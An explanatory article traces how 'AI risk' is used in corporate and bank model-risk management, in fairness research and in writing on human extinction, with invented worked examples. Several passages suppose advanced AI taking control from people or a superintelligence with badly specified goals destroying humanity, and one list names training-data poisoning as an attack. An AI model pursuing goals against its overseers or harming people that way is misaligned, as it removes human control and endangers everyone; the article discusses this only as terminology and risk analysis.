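# How the term "AI risk" has been used, from corporate risk management to human extinction

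## What do people mean by "AI risk"?

AI risk is the possibility that building or using artificial intelligence leads to loss or harm. The term appears in company reports and bank policies, in laws such as the European Union's AI Act, in research on discriminatory software and in warnings about human extinction. Some definitions cover all of these uses. For example, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, a definition adopted from the Society for Risk Analysis.

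Most people who use the term mean something narrower. Company risk officers usually mean a possible loss, liability or failure for the organisation that builds or uses AI (the corporate sense). Researchers who study fairness mean harm to people from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance or being wrongly refused a loan or benefit (the fairness sense). Researchers who worry about very advanced AI mean the chance that it causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction (the catastrophic sense). Many people switch between these meanings, sometimes within one document.

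### Hazard, harm, likelihood and severity

Risk analysis is older than AI and has its own vocabulary. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is an ISO/IEC guide for people who write technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, and severity is how bad it would be. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, points to a European scale with four grades of severity, from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting ill health or death. The grades depend partly on whether an injured person can recover.

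People often confuse hazard with risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. Crossing in a large liner carries much less risk than crossing in a rowboat, because the ship is a safeguard. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

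The same confusion occurs in work on AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that most published risk estimates measure what a model can do. For example, a model's ability to write working malware is a hazard. To estimate the risk, an analyst also has to know who would use the malware, against which targets, and what steps would lead to damage.

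### Three general definitions of risk

Kaplan and Garrick, whose examples come mainly from nuclear power, broke risk into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can list the scenarios in order of damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve that shows the chance of damage at or above any given size. Kaplan and Garrick insisted on this curve because they thought the common formula "probability times consequence" was misleading. It treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. In a fuller version of the definition, they replaced the single curve with a family of curves to show how unsure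 the analyst is about the probabilities.

In the triplet, the damage *x* can be of any kind, including money, lives or several things at once. All three senses of "AI risk" therefore fit the formula, but they differ in the kind of damage *x* represents.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is more restrictive. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the EU's AI Act closely follows this wording. But the guide covers only harm to health, property and the environment. If a scoring model refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity, she has not been injured, and her loss is hard to describe as damage to property. A literal reading of the definition therefore excludes a central case of the fairness sense. The guide does look beyond the manufacturer when it ties the tolerable level of risk to society's current values.

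Many companies use yet another definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse. Kaplan and Garrick said that an heir who does not yet know whether an estate will yield $1 million or $2 million faces uncertainty but hardly risk, whereas under ISO 31000 the heir does face risk.

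The definition leaves open whose objectives count, but the standard's scope implies that they are an organization's, since the guidelines concern risk "faced by organizations". The 2009 edition's introduction, which ISO cut in 2018, was more explicit and described risk as the effect of uncertainty on "an organization's objectives".

The same event can be a large loss, a small loss or even a gain, depending on the objectives it is measured against. Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns down many good applicants from one district. The applicants, whose objective is a loan, lose a lot. The lender, whose objective is profit, may lose only a little interest, or even save money overall if those applications were expensive to check. ISO 31000 allows the lender to adopt fair treatment as an objective, and the 2009 edition gave health, safety and environmental goals as examples of objectives. But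 the applicants' loss would then count because the lender chose to include it. The standard also recognises people affected by a decision as stakeholders, whom the organisation should consult, though the 2009 edition described such consultation as an input to decisions, "not joint decision making".

Touzet and colleagues set ISO 31000 aside for roughly this reason. They see it as a standard for organisational risk, which makes it less relevant to advanced AI that could harm society at large as well as its developer.

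### Who loses, when, and on what evidence

Three questions separate the senses of "AI risk" more sharply than any of these definitions do.

| | Corporate sense | Fairness sense | Catastrophic sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | The organisation that builds or uses AI | People whom a system judges, watches or serves | Potentially everyone, including future generations |
| Over what time? | Usually the next few years | Now | Years to decades; the timing is in dispute |
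| Can past cases supply an estimate? | Often, from fines, lawsuits and failures | Often, if researchers can get the data | Not for extinction, which has no past cases |

The table makes each sense look more settled than it is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that writers on both sides of the extinction debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. It proposes reserving "existential risk" primarily for human extinction, though many researchers use the term more widely, for any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Human-IST (2026), a research group at the University of Fribourg, reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and also found a fragmented discourse, with bold claims that often lacked support. The group has a stake in the dispute, because it argues that attention should shift away from the worst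 conceivable outcomes. The dispute is now prominent enough that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classifies how safety and ethics researchers deal with it.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that people can put a number on an event that has never happened, because probability is different from frequency. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. A probability, as they used the word, is a degree of belief. They defined it using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. To hold a belief with probability 0.632 is to be as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Where data are short, they argued, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

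So a figure for the chance of extinction is meaningful, but it is a different kind of figure from an error rate and harder to check. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probability, but people seldom have the same evidence about advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues list the obstacles: there is little historical data, outside researchers cannot examine the models, and even developers cannot fully explain how their systems work internally.

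Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who worried about scenarios that nobody had thought of. They put these into one extra category, "other", and estimated its probability partly from the fact that no such event had yet occurred. This works reasonably well for power plants, where many similar machines have run for many years. It is much less useful for AI systems more capable than any in existence, because they have no operating record.

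### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how much the three senses can differ. A lender worth $1 billion uses a model to decide loan applications. Over the next ten years, there is a 20% chance that a regulator fines the lender $10 million for discrimination. In that time, the model also refuses 2,000 people who would have repaid, and the lender forgoes $300 of profit on each. There is also a one-in-10,000 chance that a far more powerful AI system, which the lender neither built nor uses, kills all 8 billion people.

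| Event (all figures invented) | Chance over ten years | Expected cost to the lender | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 20% | $2,000,000 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals | Near certain | $600,000 | 2,000 refused a loan |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | $100,000 | 800,000 deaths |

In the corporate sense, the fine ranks first, the refusals second and extinction last. Extinction ranks last because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The end of humanity would cost the company $1 billion, the same as an ordinary bankruptcy, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it is an expected loss of $100,000, which a real risk officer would probably leave off the list.

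In the fairness sense, the refusals rank first, extinction second and the fine last. The fine harms nobody outside the company and may push the lender to repair the model. The 800,000 expected deaths from extinction far outnumber the 2,000 refusals, but someone who wants evidence from deployed systems will still put the refusals first, because an auditor could check them against repayment records. The 800,000 comes from multiplying the world's population by a probability that no record can confirm.

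In the catastrophic sense of "AI risk", extinction ranks first, followed by the refused loans and then the fine. This order would hold even if the estimated chance of extinction were far too high. If a death counted as no worse than a refused loan, extinction would still rank first until its probability fell below one in four million, at which point the expected number of deaths would drop below 2,000. People who also give weight to future generations would set that threshold even lower.

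The corporate ranking differs from the other two because it is based on harm to the company. Fairness and catastrophe researchers agree that harm to people outside the company is what matters, but they disagree about time frames and evidence. Their disagreement with each other is narrower than their disagreement with the corporate view, but no easier to settle.

Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to the last two columns of the table. In the invented case, the figure of 800,000 deaths is an average of two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does. An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed, which matters to fairness researchers. Two thousand refusals give the same total whether they are spread evenly across a country or concentrated in a single neighbourhood.

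### How much usage varies

The largest attempt to collect the competing meanings is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its compilers searched for documents that classify the risks of AI and copied out each risk as its authors had described it. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first version, from August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks as of March 2026. These totals count entries, so a danger that appears in two frameworks can count twice.

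Slattery and colleagues report that the same word may describe different problems and that different words may describe the same one. Their earlier paper notes that "privacy" covers different harms in different frameworks, and that lists of "existential" risks differ considerably. It also sorts the risks into 24 subdomains. Of the 65 documents then in the database, 63% discussed unfair discrimination and 48% discussed AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. No document covered more than 19 subdomains, and the average was only eight, so anyone who relies on a single framework to define "AI risk" will miss, on average, two-thirds of the subdomains.

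The corporate sense is nearly absent from this map. No subdomain is devoted to fines, lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation, and the closest match is a mention of leaked intellectual property under privacy. This is partly because Slattery and colleagues excluded from their search documents about how organisations assess risk and documents limited to a single industry, which together make up much of the corporate writing on AI risk.

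A separate literature review, *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate*, addresses the more basic question of what authors understand a risk to be. It covers 81 texts, including 60 journal articles and 18 conference papers. Each had to contain at least a minimal discussion of the concept of risk in relation to AI. The reviewers excluded texts that, for instance, list ten prominent risks of AI without discussing what makes something a risk, because they would have had to guess what the authors meant. The included texts still have very different concerns. Twelve of the 81 titles refer to the EU's AI Act or its draft, while eight refer to existential, catastrophic or extreme risk or to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

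## How did "AI risk" come to mean human extinction?

The fear that machines might replace people is much older than the phrase "AI risk". Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, traced its history in *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012). His timeline starts in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might design better machines, and thought this could end in a utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". None of these passages contains the word "risk", which came into the subject largely through a philosopher who wanted to compare all the ways humanity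 might end.

### Superintelligence as one item in a list

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car, for example, is a personal and endurable risk, while a genocide is local and terminal. He called a risk "existential" if it is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This wider meaning of the term does not require extinction.

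Bostrom's scheme would also cover the other senses of "AI risk". A wrongly refused loan would be personal and endurable, and a lender's fine would be local and endurable. Bostrom did not discuss such cases, and he stressed that an endurable risk can still be very serious. But anyone who uses his scheme to look only at the worst category will leave these cases out.

AI was a small part of the paper. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth in a list of ways intelligent life might suddenly die out, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Bostrom ordered the list roughly by probability but meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system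 into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom also explained why machines that nobody had built could be called a "risk". Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom held that it had been an existential risk at the time, because a risk requires only that people have some reason to assign the bad outcome a probability. This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability as a degree of belief.

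He was much less interested in the methods that companies use. He argued that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks. People learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by trial and error, because these have happened many times, but nobody can learn from human extinction that way. So the catastrophic sense of "AI risk" began with a rejection of the kind of risk management that the corporate sense comes from.

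### From "global risk" to "AI risk"

Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, included a chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote the chapter. In a draft from August 2006, he reported "virtually no discussion" of AI's global catastrophic risks in the technical literature, and no major works that he could cite.

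Much of the chapter is about how people misjudge machine minds. Yudkowsky argued that people imagine an AI as a kind of person, although two AI designs might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. He also argued that researchers might build a powerful system from working algorithms without understanding how they work together, and assume that the result will be friendly. He compared this mistake to pressing a button while wrongly confident that one knows what it does.

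Yudkowsky conceded that he had no statistics like those for asteroid strikes, and no well-tested model like those physicists use to rule out a disaster in a particle accelerator. He thought this made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". The lack of data and a tested model does mean that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think one is likely, so he needed his other arguments to show that.

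His phrase in the draft was "global catastrophic risks of Artificial Intelligence", which is too long for everyday use. The chapter's page on Yudkowsky's website has the short label "ai-risk", but this is weak evidence of early usage because the page also mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name the Singularity Institute took only in 2013. *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* (Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010) is a better-dated example. Its title includes the word "catastrophic", but its abstract omits the word when arguing for taking "artificial intelligence (AI) risks seriously". The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence.

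In early 2012 Muehlhauser began a series of posts with "AI risk" in its title on LessWrong, a discussion site closely linked to the institute. The opening post, *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* (Muehlhauser, 2012), asks readers to suppose that humanity faces "the risk of AI-caused extinction" and also the chance to shape "an AI-built utopia". Members of the community later cited this as a definition, although it is a premise, addressed to people who already accepted the argument and wanted to know what to do about it. The post does treat AI risk as an existential risk, since it also asks how AI risk compares to "other existential risks".

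*AI risk bibliography (draft)* used the same meaning to decide which works to include. It accepted works with an extended analysis of AI risk, starting with Butler. It excluded most of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how machines might follow moral rules, unless an article dealt with AI "as an existential risk". Someone who used the list as an introduction to the subject would therefore have seen "AI risk" and "AI as an existential risk" treated as the same thing.

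The comments under Muehlhauser's opening post show that even close allies disagreed about the size of this risk. One commenter compared the institute's views with those at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which also studied nuclear war, pandemics and synthetic biology. Researchers there had estimated the probabilities that advanced AI is possible this century, that it would then improve itself very fast, and that this would end in disaster, each conditional on the one before. As the commenter remembered it, each estimate was between 20% and 80%, and their product was between 10% and 20%. The commenter thought AI mattered more than this estimate implied.

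### The first objections

Within weeks, another LessWrong post objected to the series title. *Against "AI risk"* (2012) asked why Muehlhauser had not called the series "The Singularity, Risks and Opportunities", since his title assumed before any analysis that the main dangers would come from AI. The post listed dangers that the community seemed to neglect:

- disasters caused by biotechnology or nanotechnology
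- a highly destructive war
- bad philosophies that spread and override human values
- a population of "uploads", human minds copied into computers, that grows until each can barely support itself
- a single upload that takes control and then settles into a poor form of existence

The post also warned that concentrating on one doomsday scenario made the community look like a cult.

Carl Shulman, who had worked on the 2010 paper with Yudkowsky, replied that most of these already counted as AI risk. He argued that an upload is an artificial intelligence by standard definitions, so the term covered both upload scenarios, and that it also covered changes in the values of whatever minds come after humans. He excluded biotechnology because he thought it posed a smaller threat of extinction and already attracted far more money and attention.

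The post's writer answered that most people understood the term more narrowly, as suggesting a newly designed machine, not an upload, that rapidly destroys civilisation. The writer pointed to recent LessWrong posts that used "AI risk" in this way, and to Yudkowsky's chapter, which mentioned none of the three scenarios that Shulman had just said the term covered. A further question was whether an outsider who read the institute's public material would conclude that it was worried about a narrow range of scenarios, and the reply was "Yes."

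They did not find a better name. The writer suggested "Singularity-related risks", but Shulman thought "Singularity" evoked the sudden-takeover scenario even more strongly than "AI" did. Someone else offered "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change", which did not catch on.

The writer also objected that "AI risk" sounds like the risk of an accident in a physics laboratory, which lets AI researchers believe their work is harmless as long as it is unlikely to destroy the Earth soon. The writer thought the real problem was creating a superintelligence that shares human values, and that seemingly harmless progress could make this harder by leaving less time to solve it.

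### Sharkey's three uses

Lee Sharkey made a more systematic case against the term in October 2017. He distinguished three uses, which the table shows with invented examples.

| Use | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI risk" | One danger among many | Mass unemployment is an AI risk. |
| "AI risk" as an amount | Some quantity of danger from AI, whatever its source | Autonomous weapons increase AI risk. |
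| "AI risk" as a catastrophic accident | The chance that a very capable AI with badly designed goals causes a disaster | She left physics to work on AI risk. |

Sharkey regarded the first two uses as accurate. The dangers they cover include accidents, deliberate misuse and harm from systems that work as intended, such as automation that puts many people out of work. He objected to using the term only for catastrophic accidents because they are just one part of what it covers.

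He found examples of it at most of the organisations working on the subject, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, the Foundational Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as well as in Wikipedia entries and on popular blogs. He collected examples but did not count frequencies, and he noted that the accurate uses were even more common. One of the Cambridge examples came from a co-founder, not an official text, and an example he credited to the World Economic Forum turned out to be by Muehlhauser. His list shows that the narrow use was widespread in this community by 2017, but not that it was dominant there or common elsewhere.

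Sharkey proposed saying "AI accidents" wherever people meant accidents. He took his definition from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. These accidents can be of any size. They include a crash caused by a self-driving car's software, a court algorithm that has learned to be racist, a household robot that cooks the cat because its owner asked for dinner, and a superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal.

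He thought the change would help with several audiences. Sceptics who reject talk of extinction still want to prevent smaller accidents, and could agree to much of the same research. Newcomers would see at once that the worry does not involve an evil machine. Civil servants who might be embarrassed to raise human extinction in a meeting could discuss accidents and let the larger ones come up naturally. He added that engineers talk about bridge collapses rather than "bridge risk", because collapses are what they have to prevent.

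Some readers liked the new phrase. One said that people usually gave them a funny look when they mentioned AI risks, and planned to try it on fellow students of public policy. But several others thought it would mislead. AI researchers already worried about ordinary accidents, so they might endorse "preventing AI accidents" with only self-driving cars in mind. Advocates could then claim their support for a much more controversial programme about superintelligence. Another reader said that robots crash into things all the time, so most of robotics would count as accident prevention. One predicted that computer science departments would relabel their existing work if money became available.

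The most fundamental criticism of the word "accident" was that it means a departure from how a system normally behaves. The people who worried about superintelligence feared a machine that follows its specification exactly, with terrible results. Sharkey's definition covers this case, because the designers did not intend the results. But in ordinary English "accident" suggests a one-off malfunction, and he had proposed the word for its effect on people who would not know his definition.

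A more important limitation for relating the three senses of "AI risk" was that his proposal covered only part of the fairness sense. It put the racist court algorithm and the destructive superintelligence on one scale, but many of the harms that fairness researchers study are not accidents. When a government uses facial recognition to follow its critics, the system works as intended. In Sharkey's scheme this would be misuse, or harm from intended use, and a campaign against "AI accidents" would not address it.

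### Accidents only, or any cause?

In February 2020 two LessWrong users returned to the question. One argued that "AI risk" was shorthand for accidental, technical failures, and that the community should keep it that way. If the term also covered malicious use and philosophical mistakes, this user said, nobody would know what anyone else meant by it, journalists would feel free to illustrate it with the film *The Terminator*, and machine-learning researchers would stop taking it seriously. The user also argued that people who hear the word "technical" are more likely to learn something about a problem before they form a strong opinion.

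The other user cited the earliest considered use they could find, Muehlhauser's series title, where the term meant extinction from AI, whatever the cause. It seemed reasonable to this user to extend the term to existential risk in general and to use longer names for particular kinds. The user also doubted that anyone could separate the causes cleanly. If an AI produced a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, and people who believed it ordered their machines to do something terrible, the disaster would be partly a technical failure, partly a philosophical one and partly deliberate. The plot of *The Terminator* is itself an accidental technical failure, though an unrealistic one, so the narrower definition would not stop newspapers from mentioning the film.

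The first user was mostly persuaded, mainly by the historical argument, but still had misgivings about such a broad term. Yudkowsky and colleagues had written of "AI risks" two years before Muehlhauser, so the history was slightly more complicated than the argument implied. But they also meant catastrophe, so their earlier use does not weaken the argument.

This definition was almost the reverse of Sharkey's. "AI accidents" covers accidental harms of any size. "AI-caused existential risk" covers only existential harms, however AI causes them, so it excludes the racist court algorithm.

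### Safety, alignment and later names

By then the community had other names for its work, and these were changing too. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), describes these changes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (Krueger, 2026). He writes as a participant who would like the names to refer clearly to extinction, so his account is not neutral.

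According to Krueger, people concerned about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work more respectable. The term also covered ordinary engineering problems, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing, and Krueger cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. He thinks the plan partly worked, but researchers with no particular interest in extinction could then use the term too. Yarin Gal, the other research director at the British institute, described his own work as AI safety but not as "AI existential safety".

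For a time people also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that the distinction grouped research on fairness and accountability with research on self-driving cars, although the two had little to do with each other. It also implied that any danger of extinction was far away.

"Alignment" was supposed to be more exact. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented the term for the hard technical problem of making an AI share its user's values or intentions so fully that the user can safely delegate to it. MIRI had introduced it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to replace Yudkowsky's older term "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky also preferred it to "AI safety", for much the same reason that Sharkey disliked "AI risk". He argued that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what a bridge is for.

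In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" was more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to extinction. Since then the two terms have almost swapped places. He recalls a researcher recently telling him that they did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. People in industry now use "alignment" to mean training a chatbot to be more helpful or to follow instructions better. Krueger finds that "AI safety" has again become shorthand for preventing extinction, though it still covers other concerns. Opponents in American politics have associated "AI safety" with "wokeness", and he believes this led some people to switch to "AI security".

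Even people who care mainly about extinction disagree about what "alignment" means. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates the problem of aiming an AI at any chosen goal from the problem of choosing a good goal. In informal Twitter polls, people split about evenly over which of the two the word refers to. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used "AI alignment" for getting an AI to try to do what people want, but switched to "intent alignment" after others complained that this definition was too narrow.

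"Alignment" also probably never had the single meaning that some people want to restore. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* began by defending that meaning, but concluded that the word had never referred exclusively to existential risk, though that had usually been its main subject on LessWrong. The commenter was sure that Bostrom did not have "things like gender bias" in mind when he wrote about controlling a superintelligence.

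Two later names are harder to apply to other concerns. Krueger says that people popularised "AI existential safety" specifically to stop the dilution of "AI safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses it for preventing risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. As in Bostrom's definition, the outcome does not have to be extinction itself. The second name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", is a deliberately clumsy word that nobody is likely to apply to a biased chatbot or a self-driving car. One LessWrong user wanted a similar name for the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, but admitted to having no short phrase that a person could reasonably say aloud.

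Another user doubted that any new name would last. This user argued that anyone who wants a mainstream word for catastrophe has to make the idea of catastrophe mainstream, and must expect other people to weaken the word's meaning in the process. The user thought "catastrophic risk" might soon refer to events that kill dozens of people, and that even "existential risk" was only somewhat safer.

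## How do banks and other companies use the term?

Companies usually treat AI risk as another way to lose money, like bad loans, lawsuits and fires. Their risk officers list these threats, rate them, make someone responsible for each and decide how to respond. They call this enterprise risk management. Banks had a version of it for statistical models before the arguments over the term "AI risk" began on LessWrong.

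### Model risk in banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise American banks, issued guidance on what they called model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, does not mention artificial intelligence. It defines a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn inputs, including expert judgments, into quantitative estimates. A system that scores loan applicants therefore counts as a model whether it uses a simple formula or machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data.

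Model risk is the potential for "adverse consequences" when a bank bases decisions on model results that are wrong or misused. A model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as lending in a market quite unlike the one its data came from. The letter lists financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as possible results. These are all harms to the bank, though "adverse consequences" could also include a wrongly refused loan. The attached guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), describes model risk as "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole".

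The supervisors' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in approving it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. People who use a model every day are poorly placed to do this because they are less likely to question results that work in their favour. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults has little reason to complain about a model that turns down too many people.

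Banks therefore need independent staff, known as validators, to examine a model's design and data before anyone relies on it. Once the model is in use, they monitor it, compare its predictions with what happened, and check how often other staff override its results, since frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong. The guidance told banks to review every model at least once a year and to apply the same checks to models they buy from suppliers.

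A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with real outcomes only for the people it lent to, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Credit bureau data, which the guidance suggests as a benchmark for credit models, can partly fill this gap by showing how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders.

The board of directors is ultimately responsible for all this and must keep model risk within the limits it will tolerate. The bank should keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those recently retired. The more the models matter to the bank's finances, the more elaborate the system needs to be.

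### From models to AI

In early 2019 a group of practitioners and academics in New York began adapting this kind of work to AI. They called themselves the Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Risk and Security Working Group, or AIRS. The group grew to nearly 40 members, with backgrounds in technology risk, information security, law, privacy and model risk management. Its white paper, AIRS's *Artificial Intelligence Risk & Governance*, sorts the risks for financial firms into four groups:

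- poor data, and the limits of what a system can learn from data
- attacks, such as corrupting the training data or stealing the model
- problems of testing and trust, including wrong outputs, opacity and bias
- failure to comply with regulations or the firm's own policies

The paper recognises that AI can harm consumers and society as well as organisations, and it discusses at length how discrimination arises. But the possible consequences it lists for a firm whose AI produces biased results are regulatory, litigation and reputational risk, disrupted operations and lost customers. Companies that use the term "AI risk" often include harm to other people in this way, as the cause of a later loss to the company.

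The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, produced a scheme for organisations in any industry. It published its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. Forrester's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, an analysis for business readers, described the framework's core aim as mitigating harm. The framework divides the work into four functions, which TechTarget, a technology publisher, has summarised. A lender could apply them to a credit model as follows:

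| Function | What it covers | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies and responsibilities | Decide who may approve a credit model |
| Map | Identifying risks across the system's life | Work out whom the model could affect, and how |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring | Check accuracy and compare refusal rates between groups |
| Manage | Responding to the risks | Fix, restrict or withdraw the model |

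ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, came out a month later. Enterprise AI World's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Overview* explains that it is meant to help these organisations build risk management into their AI work. The standard extends ISO 31000, so a company that follows it starts from its own objectives and asks how AI might affect them.

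Academic use of the term increased at about the same time. Bernardelli and Giudici (2025), in *AI Risk Management*, searched a large database for English-language works with "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" in the title or keywords. They found 129, including nine from 2022, 27 from 2023 and 53 from 2024. Ethics, governance and regulation were central to this literature, while "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" formed a small separate cluster. The search would have missed many works that discuss the same dangers using other terms, such as "AI safety" or "algorithmic fairness".

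Bernardelli and Giudici also tried to match AI's problems to categories that risk managers already use. They classed weak security as operational or cyber risk, inaccuracy as model risk, and a system that nobody can explain as governance risk. Unfairness was harder to place because the loss often falls on users or society rather than on the organisation.

### One credit model in a risk register

A risk register is the list in which a company records its risks, who is responsible for each one and what they plan to do about it. For example, the hypothetical lender described earlier, worth $1 billion, might enter unfairness in its register because its model wrongly refuses good applicants and may lead to a fine for discrimination within ten years.

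According to AIRS, most financial institutions divide the work among three "lines of defence". The first is the business unit, in this case the lending department, which enters the model in the inventory with its purpose, data and any limits on its use. The second is a separate risk team, which tests the model and might find, for example, that it lowers people's scores for shopping at discount stores.

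AIRS uses this variable as an example. Shopping habits probably reflect wealth, which helps predict repayment. But if discount stores are more common in minority neighbourhoods, the variable also partly stands in for race. AIRS wrote that under American lending law, a statistically sound model could still be illegal if it disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group. To defend the model, the lender would have to show that it met a legitimate business need and that no alternative that discriminated less would meet the same need.

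The risk team therefore proposes to replace the variable, and the entry in the register might look like this:

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | Scores applicants for personal loans |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Validator | Model risk team |
| Risk | Fine for discrimination |
| Rating before treatment | 20% chance of losing $10 million; expected loss $2 million |
| Treatment | Replace the shopping variable and retest, at a cost of $400,000 |
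| Rating after treatment | 5% chance of losing $10 million; expected loss $500,000 |
| Next review | Within one year |

The treatment is clearly worthwhile for the lender, since it costs $400,000 and reduces the expected loss from a fine by $1.5 million. If the new version also refuses 300 fewer good applicants, each worth $300 in profit, the lender gains another $90,000. The third line of defence, usually internal audit, later checks that the other two did their work.

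If regulators stopped fining lenders for this kind of discrimination, the model would still reject the same people, but replacing the variable would cost $400,000 and bring in only $90,000. A risk officer who looked only at expected losses would mark the risk as "accepted" and leave the model alone. The register protects applicants mainly when harming them would also cost the lender money, because of a law, a lawsuit or a scandal.

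A company can avoid this result by making fair treatment one of its objectives. AIRS encouraged firms to develop ethical principles and suggested that a system's risk rating might account for social as well as financial harm. It's unclear how many firms do so. An article published by GRC World Forums, which serves risk and compliance professionals, contends that failures such as systemic bias rarely appear explicitly in risk registers, but the article also promotes its own framework.

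### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's new letter, SR 26-2, is titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The lender in the example would probably be too small, but the guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

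The text attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, narrows the 2011 definition of model risk from the potential for "adverse consequences" to the potential for "adverse financial consequences". It also drops damage to reputation from the examples. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that it would stop considering reputational risk when it examined banks. Wrongly refusing an applicant could just about fit the 2011 definition, but it fits the new one only if it costs the bank money.

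The new guidance is also less demanding. It does not call for models to be reviewed at least once a year, and it applies only to "complex" methods, not simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

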